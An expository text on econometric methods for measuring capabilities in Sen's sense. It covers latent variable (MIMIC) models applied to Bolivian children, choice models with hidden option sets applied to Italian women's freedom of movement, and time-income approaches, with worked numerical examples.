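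People who never go out pose a worse problem. Whether they go out doesn't vary between waves, so in a standard fixed-effects model they contribute nothing to the estimate of β. If we then add the average β to a housebound man's welfare at home, we credit him with the value of an outing he may be unable to make. A treatment effect measures how much better or worse off people are when they go out, which helps us value a capability set, but it doesn't show whether going out is in the set. We most need to know that for people who never go out.

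Even for people who go out in some waves and stay at home in others, circumstances may change. Yuki may go out when her arthritis is mild and stay at home when it is bad. Her welfare would then be higher in the waves when she goes out partly because she is in less pain, and the fixed effect can't remove the effect of pain that varies between waves. It would also be wrong to say that she could have gone out in every wave.

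### When tastes come from constraint

The main objection to comparing groups is that tastes formed under constraint may also differ by group. Sen's warning that people may stop wanting what they can't have applies to groups as well as individuals. Suppose that 80% of both A and B can now go out, but that B's members grew up under a curfew and never acquired the habit. If 62.5% of the able people in A go out and 37.5% of those in B, the overall rates are 50% and 30%, as before. A researcher who assumed equal tastes would conclude that B had far fewer able members, and a council might then spend money on buses that B's members don't want.

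One reply is that some of these apparent tastes really reflect the burdens of choosing otherwise. Robeyns describes women in a patriarchal community who are physically able to commute to jobs in a nearby city, but the men aggressively tell them to stay at home. She argues that if the burden of defying the men is excessive, the women may have virtually no capability to work in the city. An observer would be wrong to attribute their choices to a preference for housework. This is a good reply where the pressure continues, but it doesn't cover people who would face no opposition today and still don't want to go.

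One can also reply that the tastes are real but that the process that formed them is part of the inequality. Ackermans distinguishes two principles that lead to different conclusions here. The first is that circumstances should not cause unequal outcomes, even by shaping what people want. Bourguignon and his co-authors take this view and include the effect of circumstances on effort in their total. The second is that everyone should face the same set of opportunities. By that standard A and B are now equal, since the same share of each can go out.

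The first principle changes what we are measuring, from the options people have now to the influence of their past, though it may well be the right principle for judging whether a society is fair. It also makes the argument very hard to refute, because someone could attribute any difference in taste to upbringing. A student quoted in Pomona College's notes suspected Robeyns of assuming that everyone would want typically male roles if their preferences were not malformed. The notes suggest a more modest reading, that we should expect similar outcomes from groups with equal capability. This reading allows for evidence that a particular difference in taste is harmless.

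Sudden changes can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a town cancels its evening buses, and the share of residents who go out falls from 50% to 30% within a month. Tastes are unlikely to have changed so quickly, so if the residents who depended on the buses were about as keen on going out as everyone else, the share able to go out has fallen to three-fifths of what it was. If the buses return ten years later and the rate stays at 30%, it doesn't follow that the share able to go out is unchanged, because residents may have got used to staying in by then.

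## Treating capability as a hidden score behind several indicators

Going out in the evening is only one sign of how freely an older woman can get about. If she often goes out in the evening, visits friends and does her own shopping, she probably has considerable freedom of movement. Latent variable models make this kind of inference statistically, by treating capability as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects several things we do observe. Psychologists use similar models to infer a pupil's mathematical ability from her answers to test questions.

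Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating basic capabilities*, estimate the amount of freedom in the capability set rather than trying to recover the whole set. They assume that this freedom is reflected in many indicators, each of which captures only part of it.

### The two equations

The best-known version is the MIMIC model (short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes"), which Karl Jöreskog and Arthur Goldberger set out in 1975. It has two equations:

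y = Λf + ε

f = Γx + ζ

The first connects a person's capability to what she does, and the second connects it to her circumstances. The symbols mean the following:

- y is the list of her observed functionings, such as her evenings out, visits and shopping trips.
- f is her capability, which we do not observe.
- Λ contains the loadings, which give the change in each functioning when capability rises by one unit.
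- ε is everything else that affects each functioning, such as a cold in the week of the survey.
- x is the list of recorded causes, such as local bus services or her parents' schooling.
- Γ contains the effect of each cause on capability.
- ζ is the part of her capability that the recorded causes don't explain.

It may seem odd that we can estimate the effect of something we never see. The information comes from the correlations between the functionings. Suppose we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, and that the three ε terms are unrelated to one another and to f. The correlation between any two functionings is then the product of their loadings. If evenings out have a correlation of 0.48 with visits and 0.40 with shopping, and visits and shopping have a correlation of 0.30, then the loading for evenings out, λ₁, satisfies

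λ₁² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

so λ₁ is 0.8. The other two loadings are 0.6 and 0.5. The effects of the causes come from a similar comparison. If people on a bus route do more of all three activities than people elsewhere, the model infers that the bus raises their capability.

Capability has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. The example above sets the standard deviation of capability to 1. Krishnakumar and Ballon instead fix the loading of one indicator at 1, which gives capability the same scale as that indicator.

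To compute a score for one person, we combine what her circumstances predict with what she does. When there is one capability and the random terms follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

f̂ = (Γx/ψ + Σ λⱼyⱼ/θⱼ) / (1/ψ + Σ λⱼ²/θⱼ)

Here ψ is the variance of ζ, θⱼ is the variance of ε for functioning j, and Σ sums over all functionings. The formula gives more weight to functionings closely tied to capability, and to circumstances when they predict capability well.

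Let x be 1 for the half of the residents who live on the bus route and −1 for the others, and let Γ be 0.7. With the loadings above, the formula becomes

f̂ = 0.42 × 0.7x + 0.48y₁ + 0.20y₂ + 0.14y₃

Maria and Inés are both one standard deviation below average on all three activities, but Maria lives on the bus route and Inés does not. The model gives Maria a score of about −0.5 and Inés about −1.1 because people on a bus route can usually get about more easily.

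Some indicators, such as literacy, are yes-or-no. For these, the model assumes a continuous scale behind the answer, and a child counts as literate once she passes some point on it.

### Capabilities that affect one another

In a MIMIC model, effects run only from the causes to the capabilities. But a child who can stay healthy can attend school more regularly, and a woman who can read may find out about better housing. Krishnakumar (2007), in *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities*, therefore let capabilities in different areas of life affect one another, and estimated the resulting model using data on a cross-section of countries. In the notation used here, the second equation becomes

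f = Bf + Γx + ζ

where f is now a list of capabilities and B contains the effect of each one on the others. The working-paper version of *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* adds that some causes are themselves affected by human development. A government might build more schools because an educated population demands them, for example, and a model that ignored this would exaggerate what the schools had done.

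Two-way effects are harder to estimate than one-way effects. If children in good houses also have more schooling, that alone can't tell us whether housing helps learning or learning helps families get better housing. To estimate both effects, the model needs at least one cause that affects housing but has no direct effect on learning, and another that affects learning but has no direct effect on housing. The assumptions that these direct effects are absent are called exclusion restrictions, and they come from the researcher's judgement.

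### Children in Bolivia and India

Krishnakumar and Ballon applied a model of this kind to 5,313 Bolivian children aged 7 to 14, using a 2002 national household survey and municipal data on schools and services. They estimated two capabilities, which they called being able to be educated and being able to be adequately sheltered.

The indicators for knowledge were literacy, level of education and "schooling for age". Schooling for age is the number of years of school a child has completed divided by the number of years since she turned six, the usual starting age. A ten-year-old who has completed three years has a value of 3/4, which means she has fallen behind. The indicators for living conditions were the quality of the building, the amount of space, and basic services such as water, sanitation and electricity. For example, a household got the top mark for space only if it had a kitchen,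 fewer than two people per bedroom and fewer than four per room.

All six indicators had positive loadings, between 0.60 and 0.66 standard deviations for knowledge and between 0.53 and 0.55 for living conditions, so no single indicator dominated either score. The table shows the main estimated effects on the two capabilities, also in standard deviations.

| Cause | Effect on knowledge | Effect on living conditions |
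|---|---|---|
| The other capability | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Mother's education | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Father's education | Not significant | 0.16 |
| Living in a main city | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Number of schools in the municipality | 0.20 | Not reported |
| Number of classrooms in the municipality | −0.27 | Not reported |
| Household spending per person | Not reported | 0.46 |

Krishnakumar and Ballon say that the two capabilities are strongly interdependent. The effects are statistically significant but small. Raising a child's knowledge capability by one standard deviation would improve her living conditions by 0.13, which would in turn add only about 0.01 to her knowledge. Even the effect of living conditions on knowledge depends on an exclusion restriction. Household spending appears only in the reported equation for living conditions, so if richer parents also buy more books, the estimated effect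 of living conditions may include the effect of the books.

Krishnakumar and Ballon also call the mother's education the strongest influence on knowledge, although they report larger effects for schools and classrooms. The effects of schools and classrooms have opposite signs, perhaps because municipalities with many schools also have many classrooms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. These estimates don't show that building classrooms harms children.

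The recorded causes, together with the other capability in each case, explained 44% of the variation in living conditions but only 6.5% of the variation in knowledge. Krishnakumar and Ballon attribute the difference mainly to the indicators, since literacy and level of education don't vary enough among these children. The sample may also be part of the reason, because it included only children enrolled in primary school. It left out the children whose lack of capability matters most, those whose families couldn't send them to school at all.

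Unlike the two MIMIC equations above, Krishnakumar and Ballon's model lets some personal and household characteristics affect achievements directly, without affecting capability. These include a child's age, whether she works, whether she is indigenous and how many siblings she has. They say these characteristics govern how capabilities are converted into achievements. For Sen, conversion factors act earlier, by helping to determine the capability set itself.

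Suppose two girls have the same schooling and the same recorded causes of capability, but one of them has to herd animals every morning. In the model, working children achieve less with a given capability, so the herder gets a higher capability score than the other girl. This adjustment goes in the wrong direction, because capability here means the opportunity to be educated, and having to work takes some of that away. The adjustment would make sense if capability meant talent. The estimated effect of work was small, so the two scores would be close.

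The same issue arises for whole regions. Potosí ranked fifth of Bolivia's nine departments for knowledge capability but last for educational achievement. Krishnakumar and Ballon suggest that a gap like this might mean people don't make full use of their opportunities. Another possibility is that more children there have to work, or that they speak an indigenous language at home and struggle in Spanish-speaking classrooms. The model would count these as problems of conversion, but a child who can't follow the lessons has fewer opportunities.

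Krishnakumar and Ballon say that the scores are purely ordinal, meaning that only their order is significant. If so, average scores can't show which capability is greater. Yet they rescaled the scores for each capability to run from 0 for the lowest child to 1 for the highest, and took the averages, 0.40 for knowledge and 0.15 for living conditions, as a sign that children were better off in knowledge. On this scale, a few children in exceptionally good houses would be enough to push everyone else's score for living conditions towards zero.

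Averages of ordinal scores can also mislead because rescaling the scores can change which group has the higher average, even when the order of individuals stays the same. Suppose two children in one department score 0.1 and 0.9, while two in another both score 0.45. The first department has the higher average, by 0.5 to 0.45. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four children in the same order, but the second department now leads by 0.67 to 0.63. Krishnakumar and Ballon warn that the departmental averages have no intrinsic meaning, and they offer the rankings only as a rough way to find the areas doing worst.

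In 2007, the economist Maria Laura Di Tommaso had already fitted a structural equation model to data on children in India. Such models, which include MIMIC, give each child an index that researchers can use to rank children while allowing for differences in their circumstances. Di Tommaso later became one of the method's critics.

### Reluctance and inability

Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, object that in structural equation models only a random term separates capability from functioning. The researcher observes what people do, extracts what the activities have in common, and calls the result capability. But what the activities have in common can reflect what people want as well as what they can do.

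Suppose Maria simply prefers her own company. She goes out less in the evening, visits fewer friends and has her shopping delivered. The ε terms can absorb a dislike of one activity, such as shopping, but her preference for being alone affects all three, so the model counts it as a lack of capability.

We can see the problem by adding a taste for getting about, t, to the equation for each functioning:

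yⱼ = f + t + εⱼ

If f and t are unrelated, the covariance between any two functionings is the variance of f plus the variance of t. We can estimate only this sum from the functionings. If both variances are 1, a researcher who fits a model with a single latent variable will find a variance of 2 and attribute all of it to capability, although half of it comes from taste. Adding more indicators of the same kind averages out the ε terms and gives a more precise estimate of f + t, but the correlation between that estimate and true capability can't rise above 0.71.

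The usual checks of fit do not reveal the mistake either. Krishnakumar and Ballon report a root mean square error of approximation of 0.033, below the 0.06 they regard as acceptable, which shows that the model reproduces the correlations in the data fairly well. A model in which the same latent variable stood for children's enthusiasm for school would fit equally well, because it would have the same equations.

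Andreassen and Di Tommaso also say that structural equation models, unlike the choice models they prefer, can't distinguish between people who do the same things but have different capability sets. That criticism is too strong for MIMIC, which gave Maria and Inés different scores even though they did the same things. But the difference came entirely from the bus route, and nothing else in the model indicated whether either woman was staying in by choice.

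A natural reply therefore uses the recorded causes. If the bus affects what people can do but not what they want, then its effect on their activities reflects capability alone. We could ignore what each woman does and use only Γx, the score predicted from her circumstances. Maria would score 0.7 and Inés −0.7, and Maria's liking for her own company would no longer lower her score.

This works only if the exclusion restriction holds. Suppose each additional year of a mother's schooling raises her child's capability by γ and the child's enthusiasm for learning by δ. The model's estimate of the effect on capability is then γ + δ instead of γ. Krishnakumar and Ballon treat the mother's education as a sign of how much a society values education for its own sake, so it seems likely to affect what children want as well as what they are able to do. The number of schools nearby is a safer choice,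 although parents who care about education may move to places with good schools.

Using circumstances alone also has the same weakness as Roemer's types, because it misses any difference in circumstances that the survey didn't record. In the Bolivian study, where the causes explained so little of the variation in knowledge, this approach would ignore most of the differences between children. Some of those differences may be matters of taste, which a researcher would be right to ignore, but we can't work out how many from the model.

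### A test on artificial people

Nobody can check these scores against real people's capability sets, because nobody knows what those sets are. Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016), in *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, therefore used an agent-based model to simulate many individuals, each acting according to their own characteristics and rules. These individuals differed in their capability sets, behaviour and decisions. Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez then fitted a MIMIC model to the simulated data and compared the estimated capabilities with the true ones.

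The rules of the simulation were independent of the MIMIC equations. Generating data from those equations would only have tested whether the software could recover the assumptions built into it. Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez concluded that the method can estimate true capabilities coherently, and found that the score predicted from circumstances alone, Γx, did better than the usual score, which also uses what people did.

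We would expect that second result if tastes differ a lot and the recorded causes explain capability well. In the example with equal variances of capability and taste, the usual score, based on many functionings, has a correlation of 0.71 with true capability. If the causes explain 80% of the variation in capability and have no effect on taste, the correlation for Γx is 0.89. But if they explain only 20%, it falls to 0.45, and the usual score is better. The finding therefore may not carry over to studies with poor data on people's circumstances.

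How much we can learn from the test about real populations depends on how the artificial people choose. If nearly all of them use nearly all of their opportunities, even a simple average of their functionings will track capability well. A much harder test would include two groups with the same options and very different tastes, or a group whose circumstances shaped both its options and its tastes.

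In *CapMod*, Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar (2021) later built a simulated society for comparing methods on the same data. They calibrated it to the Mexican economy, and it reproduces many of its broad patterns. This makes it more realistic, but a simulation can match a country's incomes and spending without matching the options people there turned down, since nobody has data on those. They also put the program online with 25 simulated datasets, each generated from a different random starting point. Other researchers can use them to test rival methods, which is helpful because Krishnakumar worked on both the estimation method and the two simulations.

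### Adding direct questions

The other reply to Andreassen and Di Tommaso is to ask people about their options and put the answers into the model. Suppose a survey asks Maria how easily she could go out if she wanted to, and her answer depends on f and an error but not on t. The covariance between this answer and her evenings out is the variance of f alone, which is 1 in the example, while the covariance between evenings out and visits is still 2. The researcher can then work out that taste accounts for half of the covariance between the two activities.

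This depends on people distinguishing what they can do from what they want to do when they answer. If those who don't want to go out tend to say that they couldn't, the first covariance rises towards 2 and taste disappears from the results again. Temperament can also affect answers. Anand, Krishnakumar and Tran point out in *Measuring welfare* (2011) that an optimist may imagine more opportunities than a pessimist in the same situation.

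They dealt with this by adding personality to the model as another latent variable. Their data came from 976 adults in five urban areas of Argentina, who answered questions about their capabilities, life satisfaction and personality traits. The model let personality affect both satisfaction and reported capabilities, so that they would not mistake the effect of a cheerful outlook for the effect of having more options. They wanted to know how capabilities affect life satisfaction, and did not try to separate inability from reluctance. But a researcher could model a taste for going out in a similar way, as long as the survey had separate questions about it.

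### A score is not a set

Even a perfect estimate of f would leave out much of the capability set, because f is only one number, or one for each area of life. The single parent who had to choose between a job and caring for the children might score well on both, and so might a parent who could combine them. The model can allow the two capabilities to affect each other across the population, but it doesn't show which combinations are open to either parent.

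The scores also don't show where inability begins. In the town where 60 of the 100 residents stayed in, a latent variable model could rank all 60 by how free they are. A council planning a bus service could use the ranking to decide which streets to visit first. But it couldn't work out from the ranking how many of the 60 were unable to go out, because no point on the scale separates people who can't go out from those who can. A model can estimate that number only if it includes the options themselves and how likely each person is to have them.

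## Choice models with hidden option sets

To estimate how many of the people at home were unable to go out, economists can build both explanations into one model. A woman who stayed in either had no alternative or had one and turned it down. The probability of finding her at home is therefore the probability that she had no alternative, plus the probability that she had one multiplied by the probability that she would then choose to stay in. For any number of functionings and capability sets, the formula is

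Q_j = Σ_k P_j(C_k) r(C_k)

The sum runs over all the capability sets a person might have. The symbols mean the following:

- Q_j is the probability of observing functioning j.
- r(C_k) is the restriction probability, which is the probability that her capability set is C_k.
- P_j(C_k) is the choice probability, which is the probability that she picks j if her capability set is C_k. It is zero if C_k doesn't contain j.

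Andreassen and Di Tommaso trace this formula to the economist Charles Manski's 1977 work. They credit Dagsvik, whose paper on random choice models was published in 2013, with the idea of applying it to capability sets. The earlier equation q = r × p is the special case in which everyone can stay in and only some people can go out.

Suppose 75% of a town's 200 residents can go out, and half of those do. Then 75 people (37.5%) go out and 125 (62.5%) stay at home. Of those at home, 75 choose to be there and 50 (40%) can't go out.

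Suppose the town removes every restriction. If the 50 restricted residents have the same tastes as everyone else, half of them will start going out, and the rate will rise from 37.5% to 50%. The restrictions affected 25% of the residents, but removing them changes the behaviour of only 12.5%. A council that judged its new bus service by the number of extra outings would miss the 25 residents who can now go out but choose not to.

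The prediction of 50% depends on the assumption about tastes. If all 50 restricted residents wanted to go out, the rate would rise to 62.5%, and if none did, it would stay at 37.5%.

### The logit form

To calculate the choice probabilities, Andreassen and Di Tommaso use a random choice model of the kind described earlier. The appeal of option j is v_j + ε_j, where v_j is the stable part and ε_j is the random part. If the random parts are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing j from the set C is

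P_j(C) = exp(v_j) / Σ_{k in C} exp(v_k)

Economists call this the multinomial logit model. Suppose a woman can do few, some or many activities, and exp(v) is 1 for few, 1 for some and 2 for many. If all three options are available, she chooses them with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If she can't do many, she chooses few or some with a probability of 50% each.

In this model, the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what else is available, so a researcher can predict what someone would choose from a set of options they have never had. This assumption isn't always realistic. A woman who would like to do many activities but can't would probably settle for some rather than few, but the model treats the two as equally likely.

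The stable part of each option's appeal depends on a list of personal characteristics, X, that affect what a woman wants. The restriction probabilities have the same logit form but depend on another list, Z, whose variables affect what she can do.

The model also shows why people may gain from options they don't use. Dagsvik assumes that tastes fluctuate, so someone who doesn't want to go out tonight may want to next month. In the logit version, the average value of a set is log Σ exp(v_k), which rises with every option added. If staying in and going out both have v = 0, a set containing both has a value of log 2, or about 0.69, while a set containing only one has a value of 0.

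Dagsvik proposes converting such differences into money by finding the income that would leave a person equally well off with a standard set of options. For example, if each extra euro of weekly income adds 0.01 to v, losing the option of going out is equivalent to losing about €69 a week. This requires income data, which Andreassen and Di Tommaso didn't have.

### Women's freedom of movement in Italy

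Andreassen and Di Tommaso used a telephone survey that Italy's statistical institute, Istat, conducted in 2006. Istat designed it to detect violence against women, so it covered their partners as well as their activities. From about 25,000 women, Andreassen and Di Tommaso selected 17,350 who had a partner, were aged 26 to 65 and had not said they were unable to work. They chose women with partners because they were studying the restrictions that partners impose.

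The survey asked about eight activities: going out in the evening, meeting friends, shopping, driving, sport, cultural outings such as the cinema, taking part in clubs or political parties, and other activities such as dancing. Yes-or-no answers to these give 256 combinations, and the number of possible capability sets made up of them has 78 digits. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with Manski's approach, which becomes unmanageable with many options because the model has to include every possible set of them.

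Andreassen and Di Tommaso therefore counted each woman's activities and sorted the totals into three levels.

| Level | Number of activities | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 26.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 19.7% |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 54.1% |

They also assumed that anyone who can do many activities can do fewer. This leaves three possible capability sets: C₁ = {1}, C₂ = {1, 2} and C₃ = {1, 2, 3}. The general formula then becomes

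Q₁ = r(C₁) + P₁(C₂) r(C₂) + P₁(C₃) r(C₃)

Q₂ = P₂(C₂) r(C₂) + P₂(C₃) r(C₃)

Q₃ = P₃(C₃) r(C₃)

These groupings partly determine the result. Andreassen, Dagsvik and Di Tommaso (2013) acknowledge in *Measuring capabilities with random scale models*, an earlier version of the study, that they treat all women at level 3 as unrestricted. A woman who drives, shops, plays sport and sees her friends counts as completely free even if her husband forbids her to go out in the evening. If level 3 had started at five activities, only 36.0% of women would have been in it. The survey also didn't record whether women did these activities alone or with their partners.

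In Andreassen and Di Tommaso's preferred version of the model, 24.9% of the women are restricted, with 12.7% able to do no more than two activities and 12.2% no more than three. All the restricted women must be at level 1 or 2, so the model implies that about 54% of the women at those levels could not have done four activities. It also implies that about 48% of the women at level 1 had no choice but to be there.

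The model predicts that if nobody were restricted, another 16.6% of all women would do four or more activities (level 3), raising the share at that level from 54% to about 71%. An alternative version of the model estimates that 23.4% of women are restricted and 15.4% would move up to level 3, so Andreassen and Di Tommaso report ranges of 23–25% and 15–17%. The second range excludes women who would move only from level 1 to level 2, so the total share who would do more activities is somewhat higher.

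The risk of restriction varied widely. The model gives a probability of 53.7% (95% confidence interval 49.9% to 57.5%) for a woman in southern Italy who has health problems and no job, and whose partner is psychologically violent, poorly educated and about seven years older. At the other extreme, the probability is 6.6% for a healthy working woman in the north whose partner is slightly younger and finished high school, but is physically or sexually violent.

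In the model, having a violent partner is associated with a lower risk of restriction, which seems absurd. Andreassen and Di Tommaso warn against reading this as cause and effect, and suggest that some men may become violent when their partners go out more. If so, the violence is partly a result of the women's freedom, but the model treats it as a cause.

### How the model separates ability from taste

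An appendix to Andreassen and Di Tommaso's article explains how the data could separate the two kinds of probability. It considers a simpler model in which everyone can stay in and some people can also go out. Writing Q for the probability of going out, and β and γ for the effects of X and Z, we can rearrange their equations as

1/Q = (1 + exp(Xβ)) × (1 + exp(Zγ))

The first bracket is 1 divided by the probability of choosing to go out when able, and the second is 1 divided by the probability of being able to go out. If the same variables appeared in both brackets, we could swap β and γ without changing any prediction. The researcher labels one bracket taste and the other ability by deciding which variables belong in X and which in Z, since nothing in the formula itself assigns these labels.

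These decisions are exclusion restrictions. The model needs them unless the researcher can identify a group of people who are never restricted. Some variables may appear in both lists, but others must affect only tastes or only ability. Andreassen and Di Tommaso compare this to separating supply from demand. For example, a frost that ruins the coffee harvest changes the supply of coffee but not how much people like it, so economists can use the resulting changes in price and sales to learn about demand.

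The appendix then supposes that there is one yes-or-no variable of each kind. Let age affect only tastes, and let living on a bus route affect only ability. Suppose we observe the following shares of people going out:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| On the bus route | 60% | 30% |
| Off the bus route | 40% | 20% |

We can infer that people on the route are 1.5 times as likely to be able to go out as people off it, and that younger people who are able to go out are twice as likely to do so as older people who are able to. But as in the earlier comparison of groups A and B, we learn only the ratios. The share of people on the route who are able to go out could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

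This case has four equations and four unknowns, but the fourth equation adds no information. Given that the other three rates are 60%, 40% and 30%, the last has to be 40% × 30% / 60% = 20%. The equation count is therefore misleading here. Andreassen and Di Tommaso note that the model might be identified because the numbers of equations and unknowns match, but they warn that counting equations is unreliable when the equations aren't linear.

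With more variables, or with continuous ones such as age, the logit form can supply the missing information. It assumes that as tastes shift towards going out, the share of able people who go rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%. If the observed rate levels off at 75% instead, the model treats the other 25% as unable to go. The appendix's proof for continuous variables relies on this curvature. Another curve that fitted the data equally well could give a different estimate of how many people are restricted.

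The Italian estimate also depends on the curve. The share of women at level 3 is P₃(C₃) × r(C₃). Without the logit assumption about how characteristics affect these probabilities, we could raise one factor, lower the other, adjust r(C₂) to compensate, and still predict the same activity levels for every group. Andreassen and Di Tommaso accept that hidden quantities always require some outside assumption of this kind. They add that a model identified in theory may not be identified in practice.

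A very large difference in tastes would be better evidence than the shape of a curve. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) studies a model in which, regardless of their tastes, some people can choose only option 0, some only option 1, and the rest either. If a quarter of people can only stay in, no event can attract more than 75% of them, however appealing it is. So if a town held a free concert that nearly everyone wanted to attend, the turnout would be close to the share who were able to attend.

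### Is paid work a constraint or a taste?

Whether a woman has a job could be listed under constraints or under tastes. Andreassen and Di Tommaso put it under constraints, since having a job requires some freedom to move about. A job also brings in money and social contacts, although it takes up time. But they accept that working might instead make women want to do more things, in which case it belongs under tastes.

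We can work out from the reported averages that about 63% of the women with jobs did four or more activities, compared with about 44% of the women without. If the whole difference comes from ability, women without jobs are about 0.7 times as likely as women with jobs to be able to do that much. If it all comes from taste, both groups are equally free. A government that believed the first explanation might try to remove the obstacles facing women without jobs, while one that believed the second would see no inequality to correct.

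To test how much this matters, Andreassen and Di Tommaso moved both work and health from the constraints to the tastes.

| | Work and health as constraints | Work and health as tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to two activities | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Limited to three activities | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Restricted in total | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Would move up to four or more if nobody were restricted | 16.6% | 15.4% |

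The totals hardly change between the two versions, but the number of women with the smallest capability set falls from 2,201 to 662. Plans to help the most restricted women would therefore be very different depending on which version was used.

The data do little to settle which version is right. Andreassen and colleagues report that both predict the average share of women at each level to within about 0.1 percentage points. The first version has a slightly higher likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the individual responses. When Andreassen and Di Tommaso put health in both lists, its effect on tastes was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the predictions were close to those of the first version. When they removed the variables for partners' violence, the number of restricted women fell by 0.9% in the first version and 5.5% in the second. They took this as another reason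 to prefer the first version, but concluded that the choice must ultimately rest on information outside the data.

The stability of the totals is also less reassuring than it looks, because the two variables they moved had small effects in the first version. Being healthy raised the probability of doing four or more activities by 3 percentage points, and having a job raised it by 2. A woman's own education, which they kept among the tastes, had a much larger effect. A university degree raised the probability by 29 points compared with not finishing high school.

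Andreassen and Di Tommaso suggest that education may partly stand in for income, since many activities cost money. But if poorly educated women stay at home because they can't afford to go out, education is at least partly a constraint, and the model treats some of the effect of their poverty as a lack of interest. The opposite error is possible with the partner's education, which the model treats as a constraint. Having a poorly educated partner lowered the probability by 10 points, but if people tend to choose partners who share their interests, some of that effect may come from the woman's own tastes.

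### Hidden option sets elsewhere in economics

Economists face the same problem whenever they observe choices without knowing what the options were. A patient may have gone to the only hospital her doctor offered, and a shopper may never have heard of the computer that would have suited him best. Studies cited in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) use various names for the problem, including "limited consideration", "incomplete product availability" and, in a 2026 article by Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini, "latent choice constraints".

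Most of these economists want to learn about preferences, and hidden option sets make that harder, whereas measuring capability means learning about the option sets themselves when preferences are unknown. Their methods are still relevant because separating preferences from options helps with both tasks. According to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026), researchers have typically separated the two by restricting the preferences people may have, the way their option sets arise, or the kinds of variation in the data.

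A common assumption is that tastes and option sets are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics. The Italian model assumes this, so it treats a restricted woman as having the same tastes as an unrestricted woman of the same age and education. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) warns that something the researcher doesn't observe, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both tastes and option sets. If restricted women have lost the desire to go out, the model overstates how many would do more when freed, but it understates the number if husbands are strictest with the women who most want to go out.

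Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, allow any relationship between tastes and options, and assume only that each person has at least some minimum number of options. Suppose an insurer sells five policies and every household can choose from at least three of them. Whatever a household picks must be one of its three favourites, because at most two better policies can be missing from its set. The reasoning uses Sen's property α, by which an option that is best in a set is also best in any subset that contains it. In general, the method gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

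They applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the amount they must pay towards a claim themselves. The model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if some deductibles were missing from their option sets. This was partly because some households had chosen a deductible that was worse for them than another on the insurer's list. In this model, an option can be missing from a household's set because the household couldn't afford it or because nobody noticed it, so the result doesn't show that the better deductible was unavailable.

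The method works only if everyone has at least two options. If people may have only one, any behaviour is possible, since each person might have had only the option she took. This is the difficulty with people who can't go out. Barseghyan and colleagues show that we can still draw some conclusions if we know an upper limit on the share of people with one option. In the town where 37.5% of residents went out, suppose we knew that everyone could stay in and that at most 25% had no choice. Then between 75% and 100% were able to go out, and between 37.5% and 50% of those did.

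Observing the same people repeatedly can narrow things down further. Suppose 37.5% of residents go out on one Friday, and 18.75% go out on both that Friday and the next. If every able person has the same probability p of going out each week, and these choices are independent, then

r × p = 0.375 and r × p² = 0.1875

Dividing the second equation by the first gives p = 0.5, so r = 0.75. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) develops a much more general version. It shows that three choices per person can reveal the distributions of both option sets and preferences, without assuming a particular form for either, provided different sets produce sufficiently distinct patterns of choice.

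The simple version still can't distinguish people who are unable to go out from people who never want to. The rates would also be 37.5% and 18.75% if everyone were able to go out but a quarter of residents always preferred to stay in.

Price changes can provide evidence too. In standard choice models, if a small rise in the price of cinema tickets makes some people switch from the cinema to the café, an equal rise in café prices should make the same number switch the other way. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* describes how Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl used departures from this symmetry in 2021 to detect cases where prices or other features of a product change which options people consider. But a restriction that doesn't depend on price leaves the symmetry intact, so this test can't detect it. For example, if a woman's husband never lets her go out, neither price affects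 what she does.

Even if we knew everyone's options, predicting what they would do with more would require further assumptions. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the range of predictions that fit people's choices from known sets. For example, suppose that 60% of people choose home over the café and 50% choose home over the cinema. If all three were available, the share staying at home could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the people who prefer the café to home also prefer the cinema to home. The logit model gives exactly 37.5% because its assumptions determine that overlap. The Italian prediction that 15–17% of women would do four or more activities if they were free to is also precise because of its model's assumptions.

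*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* asks whether economists need to identify the option sets to work out how a change affects consumers' welfare. A capability researcher needs to identify them either way, because they are what she is trying to measure. Barseghyan and colleagues call for more effort to collect data on people's options directly, and Andreassen and Di Tommaso acknowledge that direct measurements of women's restrictions would have been more precise than their estimates.

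## Computing the set from money, time and bodily limits

The methods described so far all start from what people did, but a researcher can also start from what people have and calculate what they could do with it. If we know what a woman earns per hour and how many of the week's 168 hours she must spend caring for her children, we can work out which ways of spending the week are open to her, even if she has only ever spent it one way. In Sen's notation, this means computing Q from X, the goods she could obtain, and F, the uses she could make of them.

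### Free time and income

Burchardt (2010), in *Time, income and substantive freedom*, measures a person's capability set by the range of combinations of disposable income and free time she could have. People often have to trade one for the other. The model starts with her resources, such as her time and qualifications, and her responsibilities, such as childcare. Together these determine how she could divide her week between paid work, unpaid work and looking after herself, and each feasible division gives her one combination of income and free time. Income is a means to functionings and not itself a functioning, so the range stands in for the lives that her time and money would allow.

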